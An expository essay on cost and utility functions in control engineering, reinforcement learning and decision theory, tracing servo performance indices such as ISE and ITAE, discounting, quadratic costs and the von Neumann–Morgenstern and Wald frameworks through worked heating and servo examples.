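# Cost and utility functions as the single criterion for control and adaptation in artificial agents

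## What a cost function is and what it does in an agent

A cost function assigns a number to each outcome of an agent's behaviour, or to each step along the way, with lower numbers for better results. A utility function, or reward function, is the same rule with the sign reversed. Control engineers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence all describe agents with such functions. Often the agent uses the same function to choose its actions and to learn, and the people who built the agent use it to evaluate the result. The claim that one function can serve all these purposes is called here the single-criterion thesis. Werbos defends it for brains as well as machines in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*. Many engineers doubt it, and some of their reasons apply even to a system as simple as a thermostat.

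### The parts of an agent

Psychologists describe an organism that receives stimuli and responds to its environment, while control engineers describe a controller that receives the state of a "plant" and sends it control signals. Sutton (2022) argued in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* that these are the same few parts under different names. He proposed neutral terms, in which an *agent* takes *actions* in a *world* and receives *observations* from it.

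Suppose an agent heats one room. The *state* is the set of variables that describes the world at a given moment, in this case the room temperature and the current price of electricity. The action is to run the heater for the next hour or leave it off. A *model* predicts the next state from the present state and the action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual model in control engineering as s′ = f(s, a) + η, where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and η a disturbance, such as somebody opening a window. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from a numerical reward, the usual model gives a probability for each possible next state.

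A *policy*, which control engineers call a control law, is a rule that gives an action for each state. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning ignores the state, and engineers call this open-loop control. A thermostat reads the temperature before it switches, so the effect of each action influences the next one. This is *feedback*, or closed-loop control. The reading rarely captures the whole state. For example, a thermostat doesn't measure the heat stored in the walls, which affects how fast the room will cool, so designers of building controllers add past readings and weather forecasts to the agent's inputs.

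### From the cost of a step to the cost of a plan

The heating agent has two things to keep low, discomfort and the electricity bill. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control, give a representative way to merge them. With the sign turned to make it a cost, it amounts to

stage cost = price × energy used + weight × degrees outside the comfort band.

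The *stage cost* is the cost of a single step. Suppose the comfort band is 20 to 22 °C and the room is at 21 °C. An hour of heating uses 2 kWh and warms the room by one degree, while an hour without heating cools it by one degree. Electricity costs €0.20 per kWh in the first hour and €0.50 in the second. The discomfort cost depends on the temperature at the end of each hour. The agent can heat or not heat in each hour, so there are four possible plans.

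| Heater, hour 1 and hour 2 | Temperature after each hour | Energy bill | Degrees outside the band | Total at €2 per degree | Total at €0.30 per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 22, 23 | €1.40 | 1 | €3.40 | €1.70 |
| on, off | 22, 21 | €0.40 | 0 | €0.40 | €0.40 |
| off, on | 20, 21 | €1.00 | 0 | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| off, off | 20, 19 | €0.00 | 1 | €2.00 | €0.30 |

In the first hour, leaving the heater off is free and running it costs €0.40. An agent that looked only at the next stage cost would leave it off and then, with the weight at €2 per degree, pay €1.00 for heat in the expensive hour. The best plan over both hours costs more in the first hour but less in total. The last column shows how much the best plan depends on the weight. At €0.30 per degree, the cheapest plan is to let the room get cold, although the room, the heater and the prices are unchanged. Haghighat Damavandi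 and colleagues note that the ratio of the two weights selects a point on the trade-off between energy and comfort, and that the agent optimises the formula exactly as written.

Energy use depends on a building's equipment, so a weight that works well for one building may work badly for another. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for learning controllers, divides the temperature term and the energy term by constants that depend on the type of building and on how a baseline controller performs in it. The same weight can then represent roughly the same trade-off across buildings.

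The two-hour total has a blind spot: the plan that ends at 19 °C hands a colder room to the third hour at no charge. An agent that runs indefinitely needs a total that reaches further, and there are three common ways to form one from the stage costs ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on (where chance plays a part, the agent uses the expected value):

- The *finite sum* ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N stops after a fixed number of steps or when the agent reaches a goal.
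- The *discounted sum* ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + … multiplies each later cost by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. If no stage cost exceeds c, the sum cannot exceed c/(1 − γ), even over endless time.
- The *average* is the long-run cost per step. It ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times, such as an expensive first day.

Discounting future costs can change what the agent does. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on squares numbered 0 to 5 whose goal is square 5. A move from square x costs x + 1, and the robot can also stay at square 0 by pushing against the wall, at a cost of 1 each time. Without discounting, walking from square 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, with no further cost after arrival, while the total cost of staying at the wall grows without limit. With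 a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so the optimal robot never leaves the wall. With γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs about 13.1, so it walks to the goal.

Georgiev and colleagues think discounting may suit financial markets but is dangerous in robotics because it departs from the true cost. Werbos, like economists, treats the discount rate as an interest rate. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 then means interest of about 11 per cent per step, which may be sensible for yearly investments but is very hard to defend for a heater that decides every hour.

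### A running example

Much of control theory uses squared costs. Vernade and colleagues give the standard form, in which the designer chooses one set of weights for deviations of the state from its target and another for the size of the control actions. The smallest useful case has a state x and an action u that are both single numbers:

next state = x + u, stage cost = x² + u².

Here x might be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, and u the correction the agent applies. The two terms conflict because reducing the error takes effort, which also adds to the cost.

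A policy's *cost-to-go* from a state is the expected total cost from there onward under that policy. From x = 4, a policy that does nothing incurs a cost of 16 at every step forever. A policy that cancels the whole error at once, u = −x, incurs 16 + 16 = 32 on the first step and nothing afterwards. One that halves the error each time, u = −x/2, incurs 20, then 5, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of about 26.7. This total is lower than 32 because squaring makes one large correction cost more than several small ones. The method of choosing actions by predicted future cost addresses whether another policy does better still.

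### Cost and utility

Minimising a cost and maximising its negative, the reward, lead to the same choices. Georgiev and colleagues prove this for every total that is linear in the stage costs, including the finite sum, the discounted sum, the average and their expected values. In their proof, reversing the sign of each stage cost reverses the sign of the total, so the policy with the lowest cost has the highest reward.

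Turning costs into rewards by flipping the sign at each step can change which plan is best if the total is not linear in the step costs. Suppose the total is the largest value at any single step, and compare a plan with step costs of 1 and 5 with a plan whose steps both cost 3. Minimising the largest cost favours the second plan. After the flip, the rewards are −1 and −5 for the first plan and −3 and −3 for the second, so maximising the largest reward favours the first. Flipping the sign of the finished total instead keeps the original ranking.

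Adding a constant to the cost of every step is sure to preserve the ranking of plans only when all plans have the same number of steps. If each step has a cost of 1 until the agent reaches a goal, the agent minimizes total cost by reaching the goal as quickly as possible. Subtracting 2 makes the cost of each step −1, so every step of delay lowers the total and the agent minimizes it by never reaching the goal.

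The two vocabularies correspond as follows, based on the dictionaries in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| controller | agent |
| system, plant | environment |
| control | action |
| feedback law, control law | policy |
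| stage cost | reward, sign reversed |
| accumulated cost | return, sign reversed |
| cost-to-go | value, sign reversed |

Whether a field minimizes cost or maximizes utility or reward is mostly a matter of habit. Engineers usually count things that run out, such as time, energy or money. Vernade and colleagues add that a control problem typically has a target state where the cost is zero, so positive costs measure how far the system still is from it. Economists first used utility to describe what consumers prefer, so they naturally gave preferred options larger numbers. Reinforcement learning took the word "reward" from experiments on animals. Sutton points out that minimizing cost is equivalent to maximizing reward only if costs can be negative, as they would be for a house that sells solar power to the grid.

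The choice between the words "cost" and "reward" still has some influence on practice. Georgiev and colleagues complain that talking about reward tempts designers to invent bonuses that "motivate" a robot into behaviour they had already decided on. They recommend using a "truecost", which corresponds directly to a physical quantity or to money. The mathematics also allows arbitrary costs, so their advice is more about designers' discipline than about whether the function has a positive or negative sign.

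### Three jobs for one function

The first job is to choose actions. The heating agent compares plans by their total cost and carries out the cheapest.

The cost function's second role is to drive *adaptation*, changing the policy or the model behind it based on experience. If heating early turns out to cost more than the agent predicted, perhaps because the walls leak heat, the agent has a reason to change its rule.

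The third use of a cost function is to score the finished system. At the end of the winter, the owner adds up the heating bill and the cold hours and decides whether the controller was worth buying.

An agent can do any of these without the others. A 1970s wall thermostat switches at a set temperature without computing a cost or learning anything, but its owner can still score it by the winter heating bill. The jobs also need different kinds of numbers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separates a performance metric, which scores a whole policy, from a reward function, which scores a single transition from one state to the next. The expected sum of the rewards gives a score for the whole policy, so one function can serve for all the jobs.

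Reinforcement learning normally uses one function throughout, a practice several researchers have questioned. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish a reward function that evaluates behaviour from one that guides it, and object that the conventional approach confounds the two. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, grant that equating the agent's goals with the designer's is "a powerful and simple constraint", since it leaves the designer one thing fewer to search for, but argue that agents with limited computing power often do better without it. A related tension appears in slides by de Font Reaulx about what could play the part of reward in people. It would have to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and also be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. A sweet taste, for example, might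 be simple enough, but it is a poor candidate for a person's ultimate goal.

### Tracking and optimisation

Some agents hardly need a score, because somebody has already worked out what the system should do. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992) distinguish *tracking* problems from *optimisation* problems. In a tracking problem, the designer supplies a reference level or trajectory, and the controller keeps the output as close to it as possible. The main concern is stability, meaning that the system must settle near the reference and not swing ever more widely around it. In an optimisation problem, the designer supplies only a measure of the system's behaviour to maximise or minimise. A thermostat set to 21 °C has a tracking problem, while an agent that trades comfort against electricity prices has an optimisation problem and chooses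 its own target temperature for each hour.

One can write tracking as a cost problem by using the squared distance from the reference as the cost, but a controller that receives only this cost doesn't get the direction of the error. If a room is three degrees too warm, the tracking error shows that it needs cooling, while the squared error would be the same if the room were three degrees too cold. In the running example, an agent at x = 3 that applies u = −1 incurs a cost of 9 + 1 = 10. This cost alone doesn't show whether u = −2 would have been better. That action has a cost of 13 on the same step but leaves the state at 1 instead of 2, so the answer depends on future costs. The agent needs either a model or more trials to find it.

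Sutton and colleagues conceded that tracking was easier to analyse and compute, and that it gave more reliable controllers for many applications. They argued for optimisation because in many problems finding the reference is an important part of the task, perhaps the most important. The designer of a two-legged robot may be unable to specify in advance how each limb should move, but can ask for forward motion, balance and no damage. In a chemical plant the stated objective is typically to raise the yield or save energy, which a controller generally cannot do by first planning a trajectory and then following it.

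Vernade and colleagues use a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, which can be given either kind of problem. A control engineer might give each of its six joints a target angle to follow, while the usual reinforcement-learning task is to run as fast as possible. They combine the two. A learning algorithm does the high-level planning based on the score for running speed, and an adaptive controller uses tracking errors to keep the joints at their target angles when the robot's mechanics change.

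### Werbos's case for a single criterion

According to Werbos, the simplest animals may be born with fixed rules for what to do in each situation, while more advanced ones choose actions by their possible results. On this account, a brain works by making choices that yield better results, and intelligence is learning to make better choices. Both ideas require a standard for "better", and Werbos takes it from the mathematician John von Neumann's *cardinal utility*, a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

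A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices when outcomes are uncertain. In Werbos's example, most people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing, but this ranking does not determine whether they would choose a guaranteed hamburger or a coin flip between steak and nothing. If getting nothing has utility 0 and steak has utility 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of one half, so a person who prefers the hamburger gives it a utility above one half. Choices between gambles therefore show how much more a person values one outcome than another.

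What people ordinarily call goals are, for Werbos, mostly subgoals: tactical aims that matter because they lead to better results later. The utility function that defines "better" is "the foundation of the system as a whole". The step from foundation to tactics runs through the Bellman equation, which Werbos writes in essentially this form:

J(x) = max over u of ⟨U(x, u) + J(x′)⟩ / (1 + r).

U is the utility of the present step, x′ is the next state, r is the interest rate, and the angle brackets denote the expected value. J, the value function, is the cost-to-go with the sign reversed. The designer supplies U, and the agent has to work out J. In a design from the early 1970s, Werbos used three networks for this. A Critic learns to estimate J, a Model learns to predict what the world will do, and an Action network selects the actions. The Critic's estimates encode the subgoals, so no one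 has to specify them.

This is a strong argument for the first two jobs, since it shows how action and learning can both derive from U. The slogan oversimplifies, though, because the Model network learns to predict accurately, which is a different standard from high utility, even if prediction is useful to the agent only because it helps to raise U. The argument barely addresses the third job. Werbos assumes that U is the right thing to want, which is plausible for an animal that has no designer, but this leaves open what happens when an engineer writes U badly. Werbos also appeals to physics, where the laws of motion can be derived from a single quantity that nature appears to optimise. This is weak support for a claim about agents that learn, especially since the same passage mentions that Hamilton and Lagrange disputed whether nature maximises that quantity, minimises it or does something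 in between.

Werbos expects engineers to object that keeping a system stable is hard enough without also looking for the best possible controller. He answers that the most stable controllers known come from solving the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation, and that in many real situations nobody can honestly guarantee stability anyway. A mouse crossing a field, for example, can only maximise its chance of survival, which is an optimisation problem. Vernade and colleagues support this answer in part. For linear systems with squared costs, including the running example, the optimal cost-to-go can also be used to prove that the system is stable. But they also report that many designs in the literature are optimal on paper but lack robust stability, which means remaining stable when the real system differs from the model, and that engineers often cannot use such designs.

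Designers who share that worry sometimes keep a requirement out of the cost function. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learning controller for an air-handling unit whose reward penalises only the squared deviation from 22 °C. A separate rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1000 parts per million, so the controller cannot exceed that limit to improve thermal comfort.

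## How control engineers came to judge a system by one number

Before the Second World War, control engineers generally designed a system to be adequate for its job and checked it against several separate requirements. The war, and especially the problem of aiming guns at aircraft, created a need for the best possible system, so designers had to define "best". *Theory of Servomechanisms* (James, Nichols and Phillips, 1947), a book from the wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes this change.

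A *servomechanism*, or servo, compares its output with a desired value and uses the difference to control a source of power. On a warship, for example, a sailor turns a handwheel, and a motor turns a gun mount weighing perhaps 200 tons until its position matches the handwheel's. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, call servomechanism theory the foundation of the field as it stood in 1960.

### Separate requirements

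Stability was the most common concern. A ship keeps turning after its rudder straightens, so an automatic pilot can overshoot the right heading, correct too hard and swing even further the other way. A stable servo also had to be fast and accurate, with little overshoot. In an example from James and colleagues, a gun director has to swing at 60 degrees per second to reach a new target, then follow it at speeds between 0.01 and 20 degrees per second.

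A list of requirements can leave something out. James and colleagues report that engineers commonly specified how a servo should respond to inputs at two frequencies but did not require it to be stable after a large, sudden disturbance. Some servos designed this way were so unstable at other frequencies that they were almost useless when one occurred.

Requirements can also conflict. Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, a report for the US Air Force, studied servos that receive a sudden command to move from position 0 to position 1. The error e is the distance still to go, so it starts at 1. In the simplest servo that can overshoot, the error obeys

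e″ + 2ze′ + e = 0,

where e′ is the rate of change of the error and e″ is the rate of change of e′. The *damping ratio* z measures how strongly the system resists motion. The unit of time is such that the natural frequency, which sets how fast the servo would swing without damping, equals 1. With z = 0 the servo swings back and forth for ever, and with z = 1 it creeps up to the target without passing it.

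More damping reduces the servo's overshoot but delays the moment it first reaches the target, so no single damping ratio minimizes both. *Solution time*, the time the error takes to fall below 5 per cent of its initial value and stay there, combines the two and is shortest at a damping ratio (z) of about 0.7. But it changes abruptly near that point. At z = 0.70 the overshoot is just under 5 per cent and the solution time is about 2.9. At z = 0.68 the overshoot is just over 5 per cent, so the error briefly leaves the permitted band and the solution time jumps to about 4.7, although the servo moves almost identically in both cases.

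Graham and Lathrop wanted "a unitary figure of merit" that would reflect the whole movement. They wanted it to be reliable for a wide class of systems, easy to apply, and able to clearly distinguish a good system from a slightly worse one.

### The integral of squared error

Hall (1943), in *The analysis and synthesis of linear servomechanisms*, an MIT doctoral thesis, proposed an index that adds up the squared error over the whole movement:

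ISE = ∫₀^∞ e² dt.

Squaring makes errors on both sides of the target count as positive, and it makes an error twice as large count four times as much. *Integral of the error squared as a performance index for automatic control* (Clark, 1961) describes Hall's index as an indirect measure of speed. Engineers wanted a fast response, but the squared error was easier to minimise because it depends more simply on a system's settings than speed does.

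For the servo above, the calculation takes two lines. Multiplying the equation by e′ and integrating over all time gives ∫e′² dt = 1/(4z). Multiplying it by e and integrating then gives

∫e² dt = z + 1/(4z).

The first term rises with damping because a heavily damped servo is slow to reduce the error. The second rises as damping falls because the servo keeps swinging. The sum is lowest at z = 0.5, where it equals 1, but at that damping the servo overshoots by about 16 per cent, which would be a lot for a gun or a machine tool. At z = 0.7 the sum is only 6 per cent higher, and the overshoot falls to about 5 per cent. Most engineers would probably accept that trade-off. Graham and Lathrop call 0.5 "not an unreasonable damping ratio", but they report that engineers commonly considered about 0.7 to be the optimum.

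### Wiener's mean-square error

A gun that tracks an aircraft never finishes its movement, so the squared error has no finite total. Engineers use its long-run average instead:

mean-square error = lim (T → ∞) of (1/2T) ∫ e² dt, taken from −T to T.

The square root of the mean-square error is the *root-mean-square*, or rms, error. The mean-square error is especially useful when the input contains noise. A radar echo from an aircraft fades irregularly, and a servo that follows its input perfectly also follows the fading. A more sluggish servo filters out the fading but may lose an aircraft that takes evasive action. The mean-square error measures both kinds of error on one scale. If the errors due to noise and lag are uncorrelated and each averages zero, the total mean-square error is the sum of their mean squares.

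The mathematician Norbert Wiener was trying to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener (1942) recounts in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* that early designs that accurately predicted straight flight overshot enormously when the aircraft turned. A predictor had to trade accuracy against stability, and he needed a number to minimise to find the best trade-off. He cared about the number of hits, but what counts as a hit is partly a matter of convention, and whole numbers are awkward to optimise with calculus. He therefore minimised the mean-square distance between the predicted and actual positions.

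Wiener admitted that this measure, the root-mean-square (rms) error, had "serious faults". He assumed that a shell bursting within about 40 yards of an aircraft destroyed it, and that one bursting 100 yards away was as useless as one bursting a mile away. Suppose one gun fires nine shells that burst 10 yards from the aircraft and one that bursts 300 yards away, while another fires ten that all burst 50 yards away. The first gun scores nine hits and the second none, but the second is rated better because its rms error is 50 yards and the first gun's is about 95.

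The wartime committee that circulated the report added a note calling Wiener's view of misses somewhat too strong. It cited figures for a British gun with widely scattered fire, in which about a fifth of the shells that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet away. These figures weaken the objection to counting the distance of a miss, but they don't justify squaring that distance. James and colleagues make a similar complaint about wild shots. They use the rms error anyway, mainly because it suits mathematical analysis, and say that nobody had yet developed a better working criterion.

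In practice, the best predictor by Wiener's measure gave no substantial improvement over existing methods when it used 10 seconds of past data to predict 20 seconds ahead. The best design under a chosen index may be only slightly better than an ordinary one.

The mathematics outlasted the gun predictor. In *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Wiener credits the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov with earlier work on the smallest mean-square error a linear predictor can achieve. Wiener concentrated on building a predictor that achieves it, and used almost the same technique to design filters that separate a message from noise.

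### Eight indices compared

Graham and Lathrop tested eight indices on an analog computer, an electronic machine whose voltages obey the same equations as the servo. The simplest was the plain integrated error, ∫e dt. For the servo above it equals 2z, so the best damping ratio by this index would be zero, at which the servo never stops swinging. Each overshoot counts as negative and cancels an equal error on the other side, so the total over any whole number of swings is zero. Multiplying the error by time doesn't help, because ∫te dt equals 4z² − 1, which also falls as damping is removed. They rejected both indices.

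The plain integral can still be the right choice for some processes. Caltech's teaching page *Other Time Domain Specifications* gives the example of a factory whose product flows into a mixing tank. If the product is too strong for a minute and then too weak for a minute, the tank evens it out, whereas errors in opposite directions do not cancel for a gun or a lift.

Taking the absolute value of the error removes the cancellation without squaring. The *integral of absolute error* (IAE) is ∫|e| dt, which adds up errors in proportion to their size. Graham and Lathrop's preferred index, the *integral of time-multiplied absolute error* (ITAE), also weights each error by the time since the command:

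ITAE = ∫₀^∞ t|e| dt.

The initial error, which no servo can avoid, counts for little. An error that persists at time 10 counts ten times as much as an equal error at time 1, so a low score requires the servo to settle quickly. For the same servo, with a natural frequency of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Damping ratio | Overshoot | ∫e dt | ISE | IAE | ITAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.6 | 1.13 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
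| 0.5 | 16% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | none | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

These results agree with Graham and Lathrop's. The report puts the minimum squared error at a damping ratio of 0.5 and the minima of IAE and ITAE at about 0.7, with ITAE values of 2.0 at 0.7 and 3.0 at 1.0. ITAE also separates the designs more sharply, rising by half between 0.7 and 1.0 while the squared error rises by only 18 per cent.

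The difference mattered more for servos of higher order, which need more variables to describe their state. Third-order systems have two settings that must be chosen together. Graham and Lathrop could not identify the best combination from the squared or absolute error, but ITAE still had a clear minimum, at settings that gave a fast response with little overshoot. They also used ITAE to compare different kinds of servo. Three non-linear designs from the literature scored 1.9, 1.45 and 0.55, against 2.0 for the best linear one.

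They excluded the three remaining indices, which combined squared errors or squared time in other ways, because these were hard to calculate or to build into the computer, even though they showed promise. Convenience helped decide what engineers would optimise, as it had with Wiener's mean square.

The case for ITAE rests largely on its agreement with engineers' judgement. Graham and Lathrop looked at the responses selected by minimising ITAE and called their quality "a fortunate phenomenon of engineering science". But for some servos designed to follow a steadily moving input without any lasting error, the response with the lowest ITAE had a large overshoot. In several families of these servos, ITAE kept falling as one setting increased, so they stopped where further improvement became negligible. They suggested slower designs as a possible compromise. A low ITAE is therefore good evidence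 of a good response for the servos in the table, but weaker evidence for other systems.

Schultz and Rideout (1958), in *The selection and use of servo performance criteria*, report that engineers generally agreed that concise criteria were desirable, but not on which ones to use. They found the disagreement unsurprising because different servos have different requirements.

### Adding the cost of control

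All of these indices measure only the error, and the examples so far have kept the natural frequency fixed at 1. If the designer can also choose the natural frequency w, the squared-error integral becomes

(z + 1/(4z)) / w,

which a designer can make as small as desired by raising w. But a faster servo needs a stronger motor. Suppose the motor moves a unit mass, so that its force u equals the acceleration. The initial force is then w², and doubling the speed requires four times the force. On paper the best servo is infinitely fast, and no motor could drive it.

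Rediess's 1968 MIT doctoral thesis on flight control, *A New Model Performance Index for the Engineering Design of Control Systems*, describes how designs that minimised the mean-square error could produce signals so large that the equipment reached its limits or no longer behaved linearly. In the 1950s Newton, Gould and Kaiser dealt with this by adding a multiple of the signal's mean square to the performance index, choosing the multiplier to keep the signal within a set limit.

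The *quadratic index* includes the same kind of term from the start. For the servo, it is

J = ∫₀^∞ (e² + r u²) dt,

where the weight r sets how much control effort counts relative to error. A low value now requires a small error without excessive force. The integral of u² works out as w³/(4z), so the whole index is (z + 1/(4z))/w + r w³/(4z). Setting its derivatives with respect to z and w to zero gives a damping ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a natural frequency of r^(−1/4).

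| Weight r | Natural frequency | Damping ratio | Overshoot | ∫e² dt | ∫u² dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 4% | 2.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 4% | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 0.71 | 4% | 0.53 | 2.83 |

In this system the weight changes the speed but not the damping. Each doubling of the speed halves the squared-error integral and multiplies the effort integral by eight. The damping ratio is almost exactly the one that engineers already favoured, although the index has no term for overshoot. With other plants or extra terms in the index, the weights can affect the damping too.

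Digital controllers act at separate instants, so the integral becomes a sum. *Optimal Bounded Control of Linear Sampled-Data Systems Using Quadratic Performance Criteria* (Deley, 1963) defines the index as a quadratic function of the states and controls, summed over these instants. The running example has this form with both weights equal to 1, and halving the error at every step gave a lower index than cancelling it at once. If the weight on u² falls to 0.1, the order reverses. Starting from x = 4, cancelling gives an index of 17.6 and halving about 21.9. The two policies give the same index when the weight on u² is 0.5.

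The quadratic form became central to control theory around 1960, when Bellman, Pontryagin and Kalman developed general methods for finding the controls that minimise such an index. Åström and Kumar describe a period when theory grew quickly and some engineers complained of a gap between it and practice.

### Who sets the weights

Squared metres and squared newtons cannot be added directly, so the weight r also has to convert one into the other. A designer who considers an error of 1 centimetre as bad as a force of 10 newtons would set r at 0.01, with the error in centimetres and the force in newtons. An index with several outputs needs more such judgements. For an aircraft under automatic control, Graham and Lathrop propose a weighted sum of the ITAE for each output, but they give no rule for choosing the weights.

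Fifteen years later, according to Rediess, designers still had no direct procedure for choosing the weights in the quadratic index. They chose some values, calculated the optimal controller, looked at its behaviour and changed the values until they were satisfied. The resulting controllers were often more complicated than the specifications required, and they relied on measuring every state variable, which is rarely possible.

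Engineers who follow this practice do not judge a system by one number alone. The index identifies the best controller for a given set of weights, but the engineer judges the weights by checking that controller against separate requirements for overshoot, speed and handling. Rediess argued that design should begin with these requirements. In his method, the designer first chooses a simple model whose response meets the specifications, and the index then measures how far the real system departs from the model's behaviour. For a piloted aircraft, the specifications came partly from pilots' ratings of how well aircraft handled.

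An engineer can reject an optimal design that looks wrong, but this safeguard is weaker when a machine adjusts itself while running. In *Control system performance measures*, a review of past and likely future indices, Schultz and Rideout (1961) hold that adaptive systems include a performance measure by definition, because they need it to correct their own response during operation. The index was an increasingly useful aid to the designer of an ordinary servo, but it is a working part of an adaptive one. Schultz and Rideout treat the choice of error measure for adaptive systems as an unsolved problem. For example, the plain integrated error can give a bad servo a good score, and a controller that adjusted its own damping to lower that number would steadily remove the damping and start to oscillate.

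## When preferences can be written as one function

Graham and Lathrop chose an index and then checked whether they liked the servos it selected. Decision theorists instead take a person's preferences as given and work out when a single function can represent them. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard result for choices under uncertainty.

### The four axioms

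Suppose a winter night can end in three ways for the owner of a heating system: with a warm room, a cool room or a burst pipe. A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to preferences over lotteries that satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the owner prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the owner likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the owner likes A at least as much as C.
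- *Independence*: if the owner prefers A to B, the owner also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which the owner is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which appears in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem. An owner who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap around the circle and end up with the original lottery and less money. Independence is more controversial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, support it by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. The owner's choice matters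 only if the coin hasn't selected C, and in that case the choice is between A and B.

The utility function assigns 1 to the warm room and 0 to the burst pipe. Continuity implies that some lottery between these two is exactly as good as the cool room. If that lottery gives a 99 per cent chance of the warm room, the cool room has a utility of 0.99. Independence then lets the owner replace the cool room with that lottery wherever the cool room appears. A night with a 50 per cent chance of a warm room, 40 per cent of a cool one and 10 per cent of a burst pipe is therefore equivalent to a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.896 chance of the warm room, with a burst pipe otherwise. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and that chance is its expected utility.

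Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Only the scale and origin of the function are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The owner could assign a warm room, a cool room and a burst pipe costs of €0, €10 and €1,000, or €5, €25 and €2,005, but the cost of a cool room must be a hundredth of the way from the cost of a warm room to that of a burst pipe.

Squared error and absolute error rank certain errors in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently, so the choice between them can change a designer's decision. For example, a designer might have to choose between a certain error of 2 degrees and an even chance of 0 or 3 degrees. The expected squared error is 4 for the certain error and 4.5 for the gamble, so a designer who minimizes it rejects the gamble. The expected absolute error is 2 for the certain error and 1.5 for the gamble, so a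 designer who minimizes that instead accepts the gamble.

### Wald's loss and risk

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a parallel theory for people who don't know the probabilities. In an example from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what share of it is defective, and inspecting every item would cost too much. Wald adds the cost of gathering evidence to the *loss*, which is the cost of a wrong decision. The *risk* of a procedure is its expected total cost for a given share of defective goods.

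Suppose that good batches contain no defective items and that half the items in bad batches are defective. Accepting a bad batch costs 10, rejecting a good one costs 4 and inspecting an item costs 1.

| Procedure | Risk, good batch | Risk, bad batch | Expected risk if 10% are bad | If 30% are bad | If 50% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept unseen | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| inspect one item, accept if sound | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
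| reject unseen | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Even when every loss is in the same currency, each procedure has two risks, one for a good batch and one for a bad batch, and no procedure has the lowest value of both. Wald considered two ways to reduce these to one number. A *Bayes solution* minimises expected risk, given a probability that the batch is bad. A *minimax solution* minimises the largest risk, as if the inspector were playing against an opponent who chooses the batch. Of the three procedures, rejecting the batch unseen has the smallest maximum risk, 4. But an inspector who rejects unseen with probability 5/9 and otherwise inspects one item has a risk of about 2.7 for either kind of batch. Randomising lowers the maximum risk here, whereas someone who minimises expected cost never gains by choosing randomly between two actions.

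The two approaches are close. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution has a risk at least as low in every state. The inspector's coin toss is itself a Bayes solution for someone who believes that one batch in three is bad, because rejecting and inspecting then have equal expected risk. Wald's result is a good reason to consider only procedures that minimise some expected cost, but it does not determine which probabilities to use. Wald also takes the losses as given, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utility from preferences.

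### Preferences over histories

A controller acts many times, so its outcome is a *history*, a sequence of transitions that each pair an observation with an action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still applies, but it assigns utilities only to complete histories. With ten possible readings and two actions, there are 20 possible transitions and about ten trillion histories of ten steps.

Reinforcement learning normally uses a much simpler *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest transition. Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, dated to 2004 in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that this is trivially true if the reward can depend on the whole history, because the reward for each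 transition can then be the change it makes to the history's utility. For Markov rewards, they prove that the hypothesis needs a fifth axiom.

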